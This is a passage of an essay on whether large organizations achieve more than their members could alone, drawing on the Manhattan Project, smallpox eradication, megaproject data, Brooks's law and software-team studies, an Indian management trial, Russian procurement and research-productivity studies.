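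The project's exceptions to its secrecy rules also suggest that secrecy hindered the work. Oppenheimer insisted on open discussion inside Los Alamos, including a weekly meeting where scientists heard about one another's work. The Nuclear Museum describes this openness as a privilege of the top scientists, who had to keep it "inside the fence." Groves accepted the meetings, though he thought they did more for morale than for knowledge. The project relaxed its rules where people were working on the least understood problems and could not tell in advance which facts they would need.

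Secrecy helped the Manhattan Project less than its reputation suggests. The project investigated more than 1,500 leaks, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"* (2014). Most of the leaks that security officers uncovered came from carelessness or ignorance, but Soviet agents also obtained technical information from laboratories in Berkeley, Chicago and Los Alamos. The officers did not discover the spying at Los Alamos until after the war.

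### Exceptional scientists and mass labor

The Manhattan Project's scientists were exceptionally able. Lenfle's short list includes seven past or future Nobel laureates, among them Enrico Fermi and Ernest Lawrence. Hundreds of thousands of other people worked as laborers, skilled tradespeople and industrial engineers. The project therefore shows what an organization can do by combining exceptional ability with mass labor, but it is much weaker evidence that organizing people of ordinary ability can make them collectively brilliant.

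The organization still did more than carry out the scientists' ideas. Stanley Goldberg, a historian of science, complains that histories of the project dwell on the scientists' brilliance. In *Groves and the Scientists* (1995), he writes that Groves saw the scientists' work as one of many critical components. Fermi could not have built the Hanford plant alone, however much time he had. Even the most gifted members could achieve more within the organization, because it added kinds of work that they could not do.

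Historians cannot rerun the Manhattan Project with average physicists. The closest thing to a second trial is the Soviet bomb project, which also had outstanding physicists but benefited from American secrets. Wellerstein has seen estimates that it used about 600,000 of the country's roughly 170 million people, which is close to the American share. Those estimates may include kinds of worker that the American figure leaves out.

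If the two figures are even roughly comparable, they suggest that most of the labor went into producing materials rather than into discovery. As a reader of Wellerstein's article points out, the Soviet scientists had stolen plans and knew that a bomb was possible. Those advantages should have greatly reduced the workforce if most of it had been needed for discovery, but stolen plans could not supply materials. The Soviet test in 1949 also makes it less likely that the American success was a fluke, although the Soviet project was hardly independent of the American one.

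### Smallpox eradication

The campaign against smallpox relied much less on rare talent. The World Health Organization (WHO) began an intensified effort in 1967, when the disease was endemic in 31 countries, and the last natural case occurred in Somalia in October 1977. *Remarkable solutions to impossible problems* (Cohen, 2019) reviewed 118 publications about the campaign. Only 687 people, from 73 countries, took part in the WHO's program over 12 years, while national health services supplied most of the workers.

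Much of the work of eradicating smallpox required very little training. A new forked needle held the right dose of vaccine between its prongs. Donald Henderson, who directed the campaign, recalls in *Lessons from the eradication of smallpox* (Henderson and Klepac, 2013) that vaccinators needed no more than 15 minutes of instruction. They could then average 500 vaccinations a day, and more than 95% of these were successful.

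The Center for Global Development puts the cost of eradicating smallpox at $23 million a year between 1967 and 1979. International donors gave a total of $98 million, and the countries where smallpox was endemic spent $200 million. Henderson said that, with few exceptions, those countries spent little more than they had already been spending to control the disease. If he is right, they succeeded where they had previously failed by making better use of their existing staff and money.

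The smallpox eradication campaign initially tried to vaccinate at least 80% of each country's population. That was enough in some countries but not in others. In Central Java, a 1969 survey found that more than 95% of 23 million people had been vaccinated, yet the region recorded over 1,700 cases that year, nearly all among people the vaccinators had missed. Programs judged themselves by the number of vaccinations, so staff sometimes vaccinated schoolchildren and other easily reached groups repeatedly. Adding vaccinators who worked the same way would have increased the number of vaccinations without necessarily bringing eradication closer.

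The WHO came to favor another method, surveillance and containment. Each health center reported weekly whether it had seen any smallpox. When a case appeared, a team of two or three people went to the area, looked for more cases and vaccinated everyone nearby who might catch the disease. If the team acted in time, the virus had nobody left to infect, even when much of the wider population was unvaccinated.

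The campaign against smallpox worked partly because the disease was easy to recognize and very rarely infected people without causing symptoms. In Indonesia, a single worker could find outbreaks over a wide area by visiting schools, holding up a picture of the rash and asking the children where they had seen it. Workers could also check vaccinations easily, because a successful one left a visible blister.

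In India, health centers' reports of smallpox passed through a hierarchy of offices, which delayed them and sometimes changed them. This resembles control loss, but with information going up the hierarchy instead of orders coming down. To avoid relying on these reports alone, the campaign sent 130,000 health workers to search villages, and eventually every house, for cases. The first searches found tens or even hundreds of cases in places that had reported none. India's last case came little more than 18 months after the searches began.

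Henderson also bypassed the WHO's hierarchy. An emergency request from Uganda for vaccine took five months to reach headquarters through the regional office. By then headquarters had heard about the outbreak informally and dealt with it. Both examples support the objection that, contrary to Williamson's model, losses need not build up if information can travel by a second route.

Henderson considers a reliable, heat-stable vaccine even more important than surveillance and containment. In 1967 perhaps 80% or more of the vaccine intended for the program was seriously substandard, and the WHO spent years helping laboratories improve it. Kenya, Uganda, Tanzania and Malawi eliminated smallpox with good vaccine before they could set up surveillance and containment. Since the vaccine, the needle and the strategy all improved at around the same time, one cannot tell from the history how much each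 contributed.

Some of these improvements came from unusually able people. Leslie Collier of the Lister Institute in London had developed a practical way to freeze-dry the vaccine in the 1950s, and the WHO looked for field staff who were good at solving unexpected problems. But thousands of others could use the results after minutes of training. Once someone has divided a hard task into easy steps with easily checked results, people of ordinary ability can complete it together. Finding the steps is the hard part, and the campaign is not evidence that a large group of vaccinators could have found them.

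An earlier campaign, against malaria, spent more than $2.5 billion between 1957 and 1975, with 500 to 600 international specialists, and failed. Henderson partly blames its organization, which he compares to a military operation fought the same way on every battlefield. But malaria often infects people without causing symptoms, and the campaign had no vaccine that gave lasting protection after one dose. A more flexible organization might have done better, but it would still have lacked the tools that made smallpox manageable.

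Cohen warns that most accounts of the smallpox campaign come from American and European directors. They had more reason than a village vaccinator to credit leadership for its success. Henderson attributed the success to perhaps 10% technical skill and 90% organization and leadership, which fits poorly with his own view of the vaccine.

### How often large projects succeed

Henderson and Klepac counted seven global eradication programs up to 2013, and only the one against smallpox had succeeded. The programs against hookworm, yellow fever, yaws and malaria had failed, and those against polio and guinea worm were still running long after their original target dates. Seven programs are too few to give a precise success rate, but they are a better guide to the next attempt than smallpox alone.

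Bent Flyvbjerg, a project management researcher, has assembled a database of more than 16,000 projects in 136 countries, ranging from Olympic Games to nuclear power plants (*Why do large projects go over budget?*, strategy+business). Of these, 91.5% went over budget, over schedule or both. Only 0.5% met their budget and schedule and also delivered the promised benefits, according to Flyvbjerg's figures as quoted in Thought Economics.

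Other samples give different numbers but show a similar pattern. Saïd Business School's *How large are megaprojects* reports that of 3,022 projects, 27% met their budget, 2.8% met both budget and schedule, and 0.2% also delivered their benefits. *What You Should Know About Megaprojects, and Why* (2014) reports that nine in ten very large projects have cost overruns, with no improvement over 70 years. The Channel Tunnel between Britain and France cost 80% more than planned, and the Sydney Opera House 1,400% more.

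The economist Albert Hirschman thought that planners underestimate a project's benefits as well as its costs, so the two mistakes roughly cancel out. *The Principle of the Malevolent Hiding Hand* (2015) tests this on 327 projects with data on both costs and benefits. On average, costs were 1.53 times the estimate and benefits were 0.89 times the estimate, so planners tended to be too optimistic about both.

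Even so, a project can miss its targets and still be worth doing. With errors of that average size, a project that planners expected to cost $100 million and produce $150 million in benefits would actually cost $153 million and produce about $134 million, a loss. If they had expected $200 million in benefits, it would produce $178 million, still more than it cost. A project with these errors breaks even when its planned benefits are about 1.7 times its planned cost. *Forecast errors and welfare conclusions based on the Flyvbjerg database* uses simulations to argue that errors as large as Flyvbjerg's do not necessarily mean that projects do more harm than good. It also notes that the database is not freely accessible and combines primary with secondary sources, which makes the figures hard for others to check.

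Flyvbjerg also compares projects with their plans, not with what their members could have done alone. No individual could have dug the Channel Tunnel at any cost. The low success rates show that large organizations are bad at predicting their own performance, and that a leader who promises another Manhattan Project on time and on budget is probably wrong. The Manhattan Project would count as a failure by this standard. When Roosevelt approved its expansion, his science adviser Vannevar Bush guessed that it would cost $400 million. It cost about $2 billion, an overrun of 400%, which was kept secret from most of Congress.

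## Brooks's law and the data on software teams

IBM's OS/360, the operating system for its System/360 computers, also cost several times its estimate. Frederick Brooks managed the project in 1964 and 1965, after managing the development of the computers themselves. In *The Mythical Man-Month*, Brooks (1975) admits that the software was late, used more memory than planned and did not perform well until several releases after the first. More than 1,000 people worked on OS/360 at its peak, and it probably took 5,000 person-years between 1963 and 1966. Brooks wrote the book to explain why programming had been so much harder to manage than hardware.

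Brooks's explanation starts with the man-month, the unit managers used for planning. Two people working for six months cost as much as twelve people working for one month. They get the same amount done only if the work can be split among people who don't need to communicate, as in picking cotton. Some work can't be split at all. A pregnancy takes nine months, and adding more women doesn't shorten it. Brooks thought that much of the work of finding errors in a program also couldn't be split, because it has to happen in sequence.

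Brooks warned that he was "oversimplifying outrageously" when he stated his law, that adding people to a late software project makes it later. The law applies only to projects that are already late. Brooks also thought that really big systems needed more people than a small team could supply.

### Why newcomers cost time

Newcomers create three kinds of extra work. The first is training. Someone who already knows the project has to take time away from it to teach each new person the technology, the goals and the plan.

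The second is repartitioning, or dividing the work again. If three people have split a program into three parts, a team of five must split it into five. Some finished work goes to waste, and testing takes longer because there are more parts to fit together.

The third is communication. In a team of *n* people, each person can pair up with *n* − 1 others, which makes *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. A team of 10 has 45 and a team of 50 has 1,225. If every pair needs half an hour a week to stay coordinated, each person spends 4.5 hours a week on this in the team of 10 and 24.5 hours in the team of 50.

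Brooks gives the example of a job that should take three people four months, or 12 person-months. The team needs two months to finish the first month's work. If the manager underestimated only that part, 9 person-months remain, and the three people will finish at the end of the fifth month, one month late. To meet the original deadline, the manager hires two more people.

One of the three experienced programmers spends the third month training the two new ones. The other two complete 2 person-months of work, leaving 7 to do. The team now has five trained people but only one month left, so it will miss the deadline. If there were no other losses, the five would finish in another 1.4 months, more than two weeks sooner than the original three would have alone.

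Training alone therefore doesn't produce Brooks's law, even in his own example. The larger team finishes later than the smaller one only if redividing the work, extra testing and communication take more than 3 person-months, a quarter of the original estimate. Brooks thought these losses would roughly cancel the benefit of the two newcomers, but he had no measurements.

The example also shows why the law is about late projects. If the manager hired the same two people with 36 person-months of work remaining instead of 9, the other losses would have to exceed 21 person-months before the newcomers delayed the project. Training and repartitioning happen only once, so the team has more time to make up the lost work if the newcomers join earlier.

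### Surgical teams and modular design

Brooks would have liked to use fewer and better programmers. He cites a study of experienced programmers in which the best were about ten times as productive as the worst. But he calculated that a small team would be too slow for a system like OS/360. Even if ten people were each seven times as productive as a mediocre programmer, and another seven times as productive because they had fewer colleagues to talk to, they would need ten years, and by then the system might be obsolete.

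Brooks favored the surgical team, a compromise that Harlan Mills had proposed. One very able programmer, the "surgeon", designs and writes the program. A "copilot" knows all the code and discusses the design, but the surgeon makes the decisions. Eight other people support them, including a tester, a toolsmith, an editor and an administrator. If each of the other nine members coordinates with only one colleague, the team has 9 channels of communication instead of 45.

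Brooks thought the main advantage of this arrangement was *conceptual integrity*, meaning that the design fits together as if one person had made it. Two equal partners who each design half of a program have to negotiate how the halves fit and how to divide the memory, while a surgeon can decide both alone. A large project would give each surgical team one segment of the system, so with 200 people in 20 teams, only the 20 surgeons would need to agree on the overall design.

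The surgical team mainly raises throughput by letting a gifted programmer spend more time programming. The design of each segment is still only as good as the surgeon and copilot can make it, and Garicano's hierarchy has the same limit.

Modular design also weakens the law, by reducing how much people need to know about one another's work. A module is a part of a program that others can use without knowing how it works inside. If 50 people work in ten groups of five, each on its own module, there are 100 pairs within the groups. If only the ten group leaders talk across groups, they add 45 more, for a total of 145 instead of the 1,225 pairs possible among 50 people.

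The programmer Eric Raymond used this argument to explain how large open-source projects, whose code anyone may read and change, could work. Schweik and English (2007) quote him in *Brooks' Versus Linus' Law*. Raymond held that Brooks had assumed everybody talks to everybody else, but that most open-source developers work on separate tasks and only a small core group carries the full burden of coordination. Jamie Zawinski, who worked on the Mozilla web browser, similarly described most of the larger projects as dozens of smaller ones.

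Modules reduce the need for communication only if someone has drawn the boundaries well and everyone respects them. The error that destroyed the Mars orbiter occurred at such a boundary.

### Two opposite results from open-source projects

Open-source projects keep public records of who changed what and when, which lets researchers study thousands of teams. But volunteers seldom have a deadline, so these records can't easily show whether newcomers make a late project later. Erik Troan of the software company Red Hat doubted for this reason that Brooks's law applied to open source. Schweik and English reply that the law is really about the difficulty of coordinating large groups. The repository studies mostly test this broader idea by looking for the Ringelmann effect, the fall in average contribution per member as a group grows. The effect is named after a French engineer who studied men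 pulling on a rope.

Sornette, Maillart and Ghezzi (2014), in *How Much is the Whole Really More than the Sum*, found the opposite. They examined 164 projects with 5 to 1,678 contributors each. For each five-day period, they compared the number of active developers with the number of *commits*, or sets of changes submitted to a project. On average, commits grew as the number of active developers to the power of 4/3, so a project received about 2.5 times as many commits when twice as many developers were active. Growth that is faster than proportional is called superlinear.

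Sornette and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that contributions prompt further contributions, as when one developer fixes an error in another's new feature. In that case people really do achieve more together.

The other explanation does not require cooperation. Suppose one developer in a hundred makes 1,000 commits and everyone else makes one. A team of five will usually have no prolific member and will make five commits, one each. A team of 100 with one prolific member makes 1,099, about 11 each. The larger team looks far more productive per person, but nobody in it works better than they would have alone. Sornette and colleagues did not determine how much each explanation contributes, and they acknowledge that their sample consists of projects that had done well.

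Ingo Scholtes, Pavlin Mavrodiev and Frank Schweitzer reached the opposite conclusion in 2016. They studied 58 popular projects on GitHub, a website that hosts software projects, with about 581,000 commits by nearly 31,000 people. They measured output by how many characters of code each commit changed, because commits can range from correcting a comma to adding a whole feature. They counted anyone who had contributed in the previous 295 days as a team member.

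*Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* (Maillart and Sornette, 2016) gives the figures from both studies. In the Scholtes study, weekly output per team member fell as team size to the power of −0.86. Total output therefore grew as team size to the power of 0.14, so doubling a team's size raised its total output by only about 10%.

More than half of this fall comes from counting inactive people as members, because they make up a larger share of bigger teams. Suppose ten regular developers each write 1,000 characters a week, and 90 other people have each fixed one small mistake in the past 295 days. Output per member is about 100 characters a week, although none of the regulars has slowed down. When Scholtes and his colleagues divided output only by the number of people active in a given week, the exponent was −0.36 instead of −0.86.

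The remaining decline is substantial. With an exponent of −0.36, each active developer writes about 22% less when the team is twice as large. Scholtes and his colleagues also repeated the analysis without one-time contributors, and output per member still fell.

They suspected that coordination was responsible, and measured how often developers changed lines that someone else had written. As *Analysing Time-Stamped Co-Editing Networks in Software Development Teams using git2net* (2019) explains, a dense network of such changes suggests that people have to keep adapting to one another's work. In a catalog of more than 7,000 independent software libraries, most with their own small group of maintainers, output per member fell only as team size to the power of −0.12. In Zend, a web framework whose parts depended more on one another, the exponent was −1.9, which means that total output nearly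 halved when the team doubled.

The Zend project comes closest to showing what Brooks described, because its total output was lower when more people contributed. But Zend also required contributors to write tests for all new code and follow strict style rules, so its developers may have written less because they were writing better software.

### Larger teams and successful projects

Schweik and English measured success instead of output. They classified 107,747 projects on SourceForge, another hosting site, using 2006 data. They counted a project as successful if it had at least three releases over six months or more and more than a handful of downloads. Their main comparison covered 46,374 projects that had released some software and had either succeeded or been abandoned.

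Each additional developer multiplied the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by about 1.24. Among projects with one developer, 26% succeeded, compared with 58% of those with six and 74% of those with eleven. Schweik and English concluded that the data favored what Raymond calls Linus's law, "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow," over Brooks's law.

This result is consistent with falling output per person. A project with six developers can outlast one with a single developer simply because it survives when someone loses interest. If each of six people independently had a 26% chance of keeping a project going, at least one would do so about 83% of the time. The actual success rate was 58%, so the additional developers helped less than independent volunteers would have.

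Success may also cause teams to grow, because programmers like to join projects that are already doing well, partly to show their skills to more people. Schweik and English call this a chicken-and-egg problem and accept that they cannot solve it with data from a single point in time. They suspect that both effects are real. To separate them, researchers would need to follow projects over time and see whether new developers arrived before or after the success.

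### Why similar data gave opposite answers

Maillart and Sornette thought the two GitHub studies disagreed mostly because they looked at different projects. Of the 164 projects in the first study, 134 had fewer than 50 developers, whereas Scholtes and his colleagues had deliberately chosen projects with more than 50. Maillart and Sornette concluded that superlinear growth holds for up to about 30 to 50 people working at the same time, and that the Scholtes results may hold for larger projects.

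Gut and Goldman (2024) tested this explanation in *Revisiting Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* by applying each team's method to the other team's projects. The table shows how many projects had superlinear growth under each combination, and the results after they corrected a likely source of bias in each method.

| Method | Projects from the Sornette study | Projects from the Scholtes study |
|---|---|---|
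| Sornette, original | 147 of 148 | 55 of 58 |
| Sornette, corrected | 134 of 148 | 42 of 58 |
| Scholtes, original | 29 of 159 | 0 of 58 |
| Scholtes, corrected | 65 of 150 | 11 of 57 |

Differences between projects explain only a small part of the disagreement. With the original Sornette method, nearly all the large projects appear superlinear, and with the original Scholtes method, most of the small ones don't.

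The correction concerns which exponents Sornette and colleagues averaged. They estimated a separate exponent for each 250-day period of a project. Gut and Goldman could reproduce the published averages only by leaving out every period whose exponent was not clearly different from zero, which removes mostly low values. Suppose a project has exponents of 0.2, 0.5, 1.2, 1.4 and 1.7 in five periods. Their average is 1.0, which means output grows in proportion to team size. Without the two lowest, the average is 1.43, and output appears to grow much faster than team size.

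Developers often write a program privately and then upload it to GitHub. The records then show one or two people producing months of work in a few days, which makes small teams look extraordinarily productive. To reduce this effect, Gut and Goldman corrected the Scholtes method by dropping each project's first 330 days.

The two corrections together still leave about half of the disagreement. Across all projects, the corrected Sornette method finds superlinear growth in about 85% and the corrected Scholtes method in about 37%. The rest may come partly from the different ways of counting people. Sornette and colleagues counted only those active in the same five days. Just before a release, more developers are active and each does more, because they want to finish. If five people make two commits each in a quiet week and ten people make five each in a busy one, output rises fivefold while the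 number of active people only doubles. The release caused both increases, and the larger group need not have made anyone more productive.

The two sides also argued about whether commits are a fair measure. Scholtes and his colleagues objected that every active developer makes at least one commit by definition, so the total must grow at least in proportion to the number of developers. Maillart and Sornette correctly replied that a minimum of one commit each doesn't force proportional growth in teams of ordinary size. In their example, five developers make 32 commits and 25 developers make 86, which is less than three times as many, although everyone makes at least two.

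The choice between commits and characters probably matters less than either side thought. Gote, Mavrodiev and colleagues (2022), in *Big Data = Big Insights?*, compared eight measures of output, including commits, characters, lines and code complexity. Most of them agreed closely, and all eight fell as teams grew. But they all measure how much code people changed rather than how valuable the changes were. Maillart and Sornette point out that a tiny edit can close a serious security hole.

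### How much a larger team adds

Gote and colleagues provide the best estimate of the effect's size. They chose 201 GitHub projects so that teams of every size, from 2 to 1,711 people, were reasonably well represented. They also removed copies of other projects, combined accounts belonging to the same person, and excluded unusually large commits that might be uploads of old code. But all three researchers who wrote the earlier Scholtes study also worked on this one, so it does not independently confirm the earlier results.

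They found that a team twice as large had 22% to 30% less output per member, depending on the measure, so its total output was still 40% to 56% higher. These figures compare teams whose members edit the code of the same number of colleagues and make the same share of their edits to colleagues' code.

That comparison may exaggerate the loss. People who write more code also tend to edit more of their colleagues' code, so their number of colleagues is partly a result of their productivity. Without these adjustments, doubling a team was associated with a fall of only 13% to 21% in output per member, and total output rose by 58% to 74%. Team size also explained little of the variation, and some small teams produced thousands of times as much per member as others.

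The evidence for gains among small teams is weaker but comes from several studies. Gut and Goldman describe work by Murić and colleagues on GitHub projects with fewer than 20 contributors. Output grew faster than team size, though less so beyond ten people. Teams did better when a few developers did most of the work and others contributed occasionally, much as in a surgical team. Gote and colleagues found signs that the best team size was 7 on one measure and 19 on another, but these signs disappeared after the adjustments. The researchers suggest that in studies with many small teams, the benefits of closer collaboration can look like a benefit of size.

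The data on commercial software are no clearer. Gut and Goldman also summarize a study by Lavazza and colleagues of industry projects, in which they measured output by what the software could do instead of by the amount of code. In most cases they found no statistically reliable advantage or disadvantage of scale. Projects in the programming languages Java and Visual Basic showed an advantage, and those in PL/I, an older language, showed a disadvantage.

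The best-supported finding is that beyond a few dozen people, each additional developer usually adds less than the one before but still adds something. Total output in Gote and colleagues' data shows no peak, even in teams of over a thousand, whereas it does peak in the example based on Becker and Murphy's model. One likely reason is that everyone in that example coordinates with everyone else, which real developers do not do. Volunteers can also leave when a project wastes their time, so a project that has grown too large may shrink before researchers notice. IBM's programmers were less free to leave, so open-source data may understate the harm done when a manager assigns too many people to a task.

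OS/360 is better evidence of how hard a program a team can write than the repository studies, none of which measures this. Even under Brooks's generous assumptions, one excellent programmer working alone would have needed about 100 years to write it.

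## Firms, state agencies and research workforces in economic data

Developers in larger software teams usually write less code each, but workers in larger firms usually produce more each. Large firms also tend to have more machinery per worker and better-trained staff, so size is only one of several possible reasons for their higher output per worker. Coordination problems may still reduce what each factory worker produces.

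Firms may also be large because they are productive. In a 1978 model by the economist Robert Lucas, some people are better managers than others and therefore run larger firms. Suppose a worker costs $40,000 a year. A skilled manager who can get $50,000 of output from that worker will hire her, but a poor manager who can get only $38,000 will not. The skilled manager ends up with a larger and more productive firm, even if its size does not raise its productivity.

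In other places, a firm's size has little to do with how well it is managed. In *Does Management Matter?*, an early draft of a study of Indian textile firms, Bloom, Eifert and colleagues (2010) found that the best predictor of a firm's size was the number of men in the owner's family. Owners feared that outsiders would steal, for instance by buying yarn at inflated prices in return for kickbacks, so they gave senior jobs only to relatives. Each additional factory needed another trusted relative to run it. The best-managed firm in the sample had only one plant because its founder had no brothers or sons.

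It is better to test what organization adds by changing how a firm is organized while keeping its workers and machines the same, since comparing large firms with small ones cannot show this.

### A randomized trial in Indian weaving plants

Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues ran such a test near Mumbai between 2008 and 2011. They approached 66 firms that wove cotton cloth and offered them free management consulting if their senior managers would spend one day a week on it. Seventeen firms agreed, and they did not differ significantly from the others in assets or quality of management. On average, the seventeen had about 270 employees and $7.5 million in annual sales.

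*Do Management Interventions Last?* (Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment with 17 firms that had 28 plants, 20 of which took part directly. The researchers randomly assigned the firms to a treatment group or a control group. Consultants spent a month at each of the 20 plants, assessing how managers ran it and recommending improvements from a list of 38 standard practices. Only the plants in the treatment group then got four more months of help putting the advice into practice.

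The practices were simple, such as maintaining looms regularly, tracking yarn stocks and meeting daily about quality. Before the trial, 93% of the treatment plants recorded defects in their cloth, but only 29% monitored these records daily or by type of defect, and none had a standard way of acting on them.

The treatment plants used about a quarter of the 38 practices at the start, and this share rose by 38 percentage points, compared with 12 in the control plants. Output in the treatment plants increased by 9.4% relative to the control plants. Productivity, meaning output relative to all the labor, materials and equipment used, rose more, by 16.6%, because the plants also held less stock and needed fewer people to mend faulty cloth. The researchers estimated that profit rose by about $325,000 per plant per year. Since the control plants also received advice and acted on some of it, the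 full effect of better management was probably larger.

In the 2013 published version of the study, Bloom and colleagues added that the treatment firms opened more plants within three years. Better management therefore made firms larger, as in Lucas's model.

J-PAL's *Increasing Firm Productivity through Management Consulting Services in India* suggests that the owners had not done all this before mostly because they lacked information. They didn't expect measuring defects to raise profits, and they had never heard of some of the less common practices. Competition did not force them to learn, because a well-run rival without enough brothers and sons could not expand and take their customers.

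When the researchers returned in 2017, the treatment plants had dropped some practices but still used 46% of them, compared with 32% in the control plants. Managers were more likely to drop a practice when the plant manager had changed or the directors were busy. Output per worker was about 35% higher than in the control plants, though this is a rough estimate because the researchers could not afford to collect detailed production records again.

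The practices had also spread to plants that the treatment firms owned but the consultants had never advised. By 2017 these plants were managed almost as well as the treatment plants. Few practices had demonstrably spread between firms. A firm with several plants can thus learn a method once and use it in all of them, an advantage of size that is easy to overlook if one considers only how much work coordination takes.

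The trial covered only seventeen firms. They started out badly managed, so well-run firms would probably gain less. The consultants brought methods that other companies had already developed. The trial shows that the same people can get considerably more done when someone organizes them better. The plants made more of the same cloth with less waste, but they did not take on work that had been beyond them.

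### Officials and organizations in Russian procurement

In *Individuals and Organizations as Sources of State Effectiveness*, Best, Hjort and Szakonyi (2023) measured how much a state's effectiveness depends on the organization and how much on the person doing the work. They used data on 16 million purchases by Russian public bodies between 2011 and 2016. They chose standard manufactured goods because the buyer's main task with such goods is to pay as little as possible.

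Each purchase involved an organization, such as a school or hospital, and a procurement official. The organization specified what it needed and set a maximum price. The official ran the auction and led the review of which suppliers could take part. On average, each official worked with about five organizations and each organization worked with about five officials, which makes it possible to separate their effects. If one official pays 10% more than another at both a school and a hospital, the difference is probably due to the official, but if both officials pay 10% more at the hospital, it is probably due to the hospital.

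The researchers observed organizations switching officials 65,000 times. When an organization replaced one of the worst 25% of officials with one of the best 25%, the prices it paid fell by about 18%. Prices had not been falling beforehand, which suggests that the new official caused the drop.

By the researchers' preferred method, individual officials explain 21% of the variation in prices, organizations explain 26%, and the two together explain 39%. These percentages compare standard deviations, which measure how widely prices are spread. Statisticians more often divide up the variance, the square of the standard deviation. By that measure, officials account for about 4% of the variation, organizations for about 7%, and the two together for about 15%. The 15% is larger than the sum of the separate figures because better officials tended to work with better organizations.

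On either measure, the organization matters at least as much as the individual. But the organization's share includes everything that stays the same when one official replaces another. A remote hospital may pay more because deliveries cost more, however well its staff work together. The researchers' controls for region remove only part of this effect.

It is also hard to know whether two buyers bought the same thing. Best and colleagues used software to sort contracts into narrow categories by their wording, but typical prices within a category still differed by a factor of more than three. For medicines, which they could identify as precisely as a barcode would, the factor was about 1.5. Officials and organizations together explained 20% of the spread in medicine prices by the researchers' preferred method, which they trust less in this smaller sample, and 30% to 40% by the other methods.

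The better officials mainly attracted more bidders. One official buying winter boots for an orphanage disqualified a supplier whose application didn't give the height of the sole and heel. Only two bids came in, and the orphanage paid almost the maximum price. The researchers estimate that raising the worst quarter of officials and organizations to the 75th percentile would save the Russian state about $10 billion a year.

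The effect of a rule also depended on which officials applied it. For part of the period, suppliers of certain foreign goods received only 85% of their bid if they won against a Russian product. This rule lowered prices by 12% in auctions run by the least effective quarter of officials, because more Russian firms entered auctions that had previously attracted few bidders. In auctions run by the most effective quarter, it lowered prices by only 0.7%. An organization that copies a successful rule from another may therefore get a different result with its own staff.

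Any of these officials could buy boots, so the study measures how well organizations perform a task that every member could do. In research, by contrast, nobody knows beforehand whether anyone can solve a given problem.

### More researchers for each doubling

For half a century, the number of transistors that fit on a computer chip has doubled about every two years, a pattern known as Moore's law. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) found that the industry now needs more than 18 times as many researchers for each doubling as it did in the early 1970s.

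They treat growth as the number of researchers multiplied by the average researcher's productivity. If density keeps growing at the same percentage rate while the number of researchers rises 18-fold, the average researcher's contribution to that rate must have fallen to one eighteenth of its earlier level. Over roughly four decades, this is a decline of about 7% a year. They also found declines in the other industries, products and firms they examined, and the blog Nintil cites a later study that applied the same method outside the United States.

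This does not mean that researchers now achieve less in absolute terms. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objects that each doubling is a far bigger step than the one before. After 25 doublings, a chip is more than 30 million times as dense as at the start, and the next doubling adds that much again. If 18 times as many researchers produce that doubling, each adds well over a million times as much density as a researcher did in the 1970s.

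Both calculations are correct, but they answer different questions. Clancy explains in *Innovation gets (mostly) harder* that the study was originally meant to test a prediction of certain economic growth models, that a constant number of researchers produces growth at a constant percentage rate. The semiconductor figures contradict that prediction, but they don't show that today's researchers are less able or more wasteful.

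The totals also don't show that the size of the research workforce caused the decline. The effort of coordinating more people could explain it, as could duplicated work in competing companies or more time spent on administration. But the problems may also have become harder because the easiest improvements came first. The number of researchers and the difficulty of the problems rose together, so the totals alone cannot separate the two explanations.

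If large research staffs were the main cause of the decline, a chip company could regain most of the lost productivity by shrinking its research staff to the size of a 1970s laboratory. Companies could easily have tried this and had a strong financial incentive to do so, yet small laboratories have not taken over the industry. This is one reason to favor the explanation that research problems have become harder. Coordination may still account for part of the 18-fold decline, but probably not most of it.

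The semiconductor record is also some evidence about the capability ceiling. Each generation of chips was harder to make than the last, and the industry kept succeeding. However, later researchers also had better tools and their predecessors' knowledge. A workforce of today's size in 1971 could not have skipped straight to a modern chip, and nobody knows how much sooner it would have produced one.

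### The burden of knowledge

In a 2009 paper, the economist Benjamin Jones (not the Charles Jones who worked on the semiconductor study) proposed a reason why research might get harder. He argued that every discovery adds to what the next generation must learn before it can make its own. He called this the burden of knowledge.

People can respond by studying for longer. A scientist who reaches the frontier of a field at 25 and retires at 65 has 40 years for research. If she reaches it at 30, she has 35, an eighth less. People can also specialize more narrowly and work in teams. Suppose a problem requires ten years of study in chemistry and ten in statistics. Few people will do both, but a chemist and a statistician can work on it together after ten years each. Jones found that inventors had become older at their first invention, more specialized and more likely to work in teams.

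If Jones is right, the growth of teams and the fall in output per researcher have the same cause. Larger teams would then appear alongside falling productivity even if teamwork itself did not make researchers less productive. As in the pencil example, teams would also be able to solve problems that take more than a lifetime of learning. Jones's argument also implies that science needs ever larger groups just to keep advancing at the same rate.

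A better theory can replace many separate facts, and students now learn in a year of calculus what took the best mathematicians of the seventeenth century decades to work out. The burden of knowledge grows only if new knowledge accumulates faster than people simplify the old.

### Team size and disruption

Larger teams may be worse at finding new directions, even if they can solve problems that individuals can't. In *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology* (2019), Wu, Wang and Evans analyzed more than 65 million papers, patents and software products from 1954 to 2014. They concluded that large teams mostly build on recent, popular ideas, while small teams more often draw on older, neglected ones and change the direction of a field.

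Their measure, the disruption index, depends on how later authors cite a paper. If a paper replaces earlier work, later authors should cite it without also citing the papers that it built on. If it develops earlier work, they should cite both. The index is

(F − B) / (F + B + R),

where F is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, B is the number that cite both, and R is the number that cite only its references. If 30 later papers cite only the new paper, 10 cite both and 60 cite only the references, the score is (30 − 10) / 100, or 0.2. Scores range from −1 for pure development to 1 for pure disruption.

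Average scores fell as teams grew. Differences in topic and research design explained part of the decline, but most of it remained when Wu and his colleagues compared work by the same people in teams of different sizes. Wu's colleague James Evans told UChicago News in *Bigger teams aren't always better in science and tech* that funders should act more like venture capitalists and back many small, largely disconnected projects. The Manhattan Project tried several methods at once for similar reasons.

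The index has well-known weaknesses. *Introducing multiverse analysis to bibliometrics* (2025) points out that a paper with no recorded references automatically gets the highest possible score, although references are usually missing because the database is incomplete. Larrègue and Gingras (2026), in *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation*, object more broadly that the index doesn't capture what people mean by disruption and that citing is a complex social practice. For instance, scientists may cite a paper because it is famous or because a reviewer asked them to.

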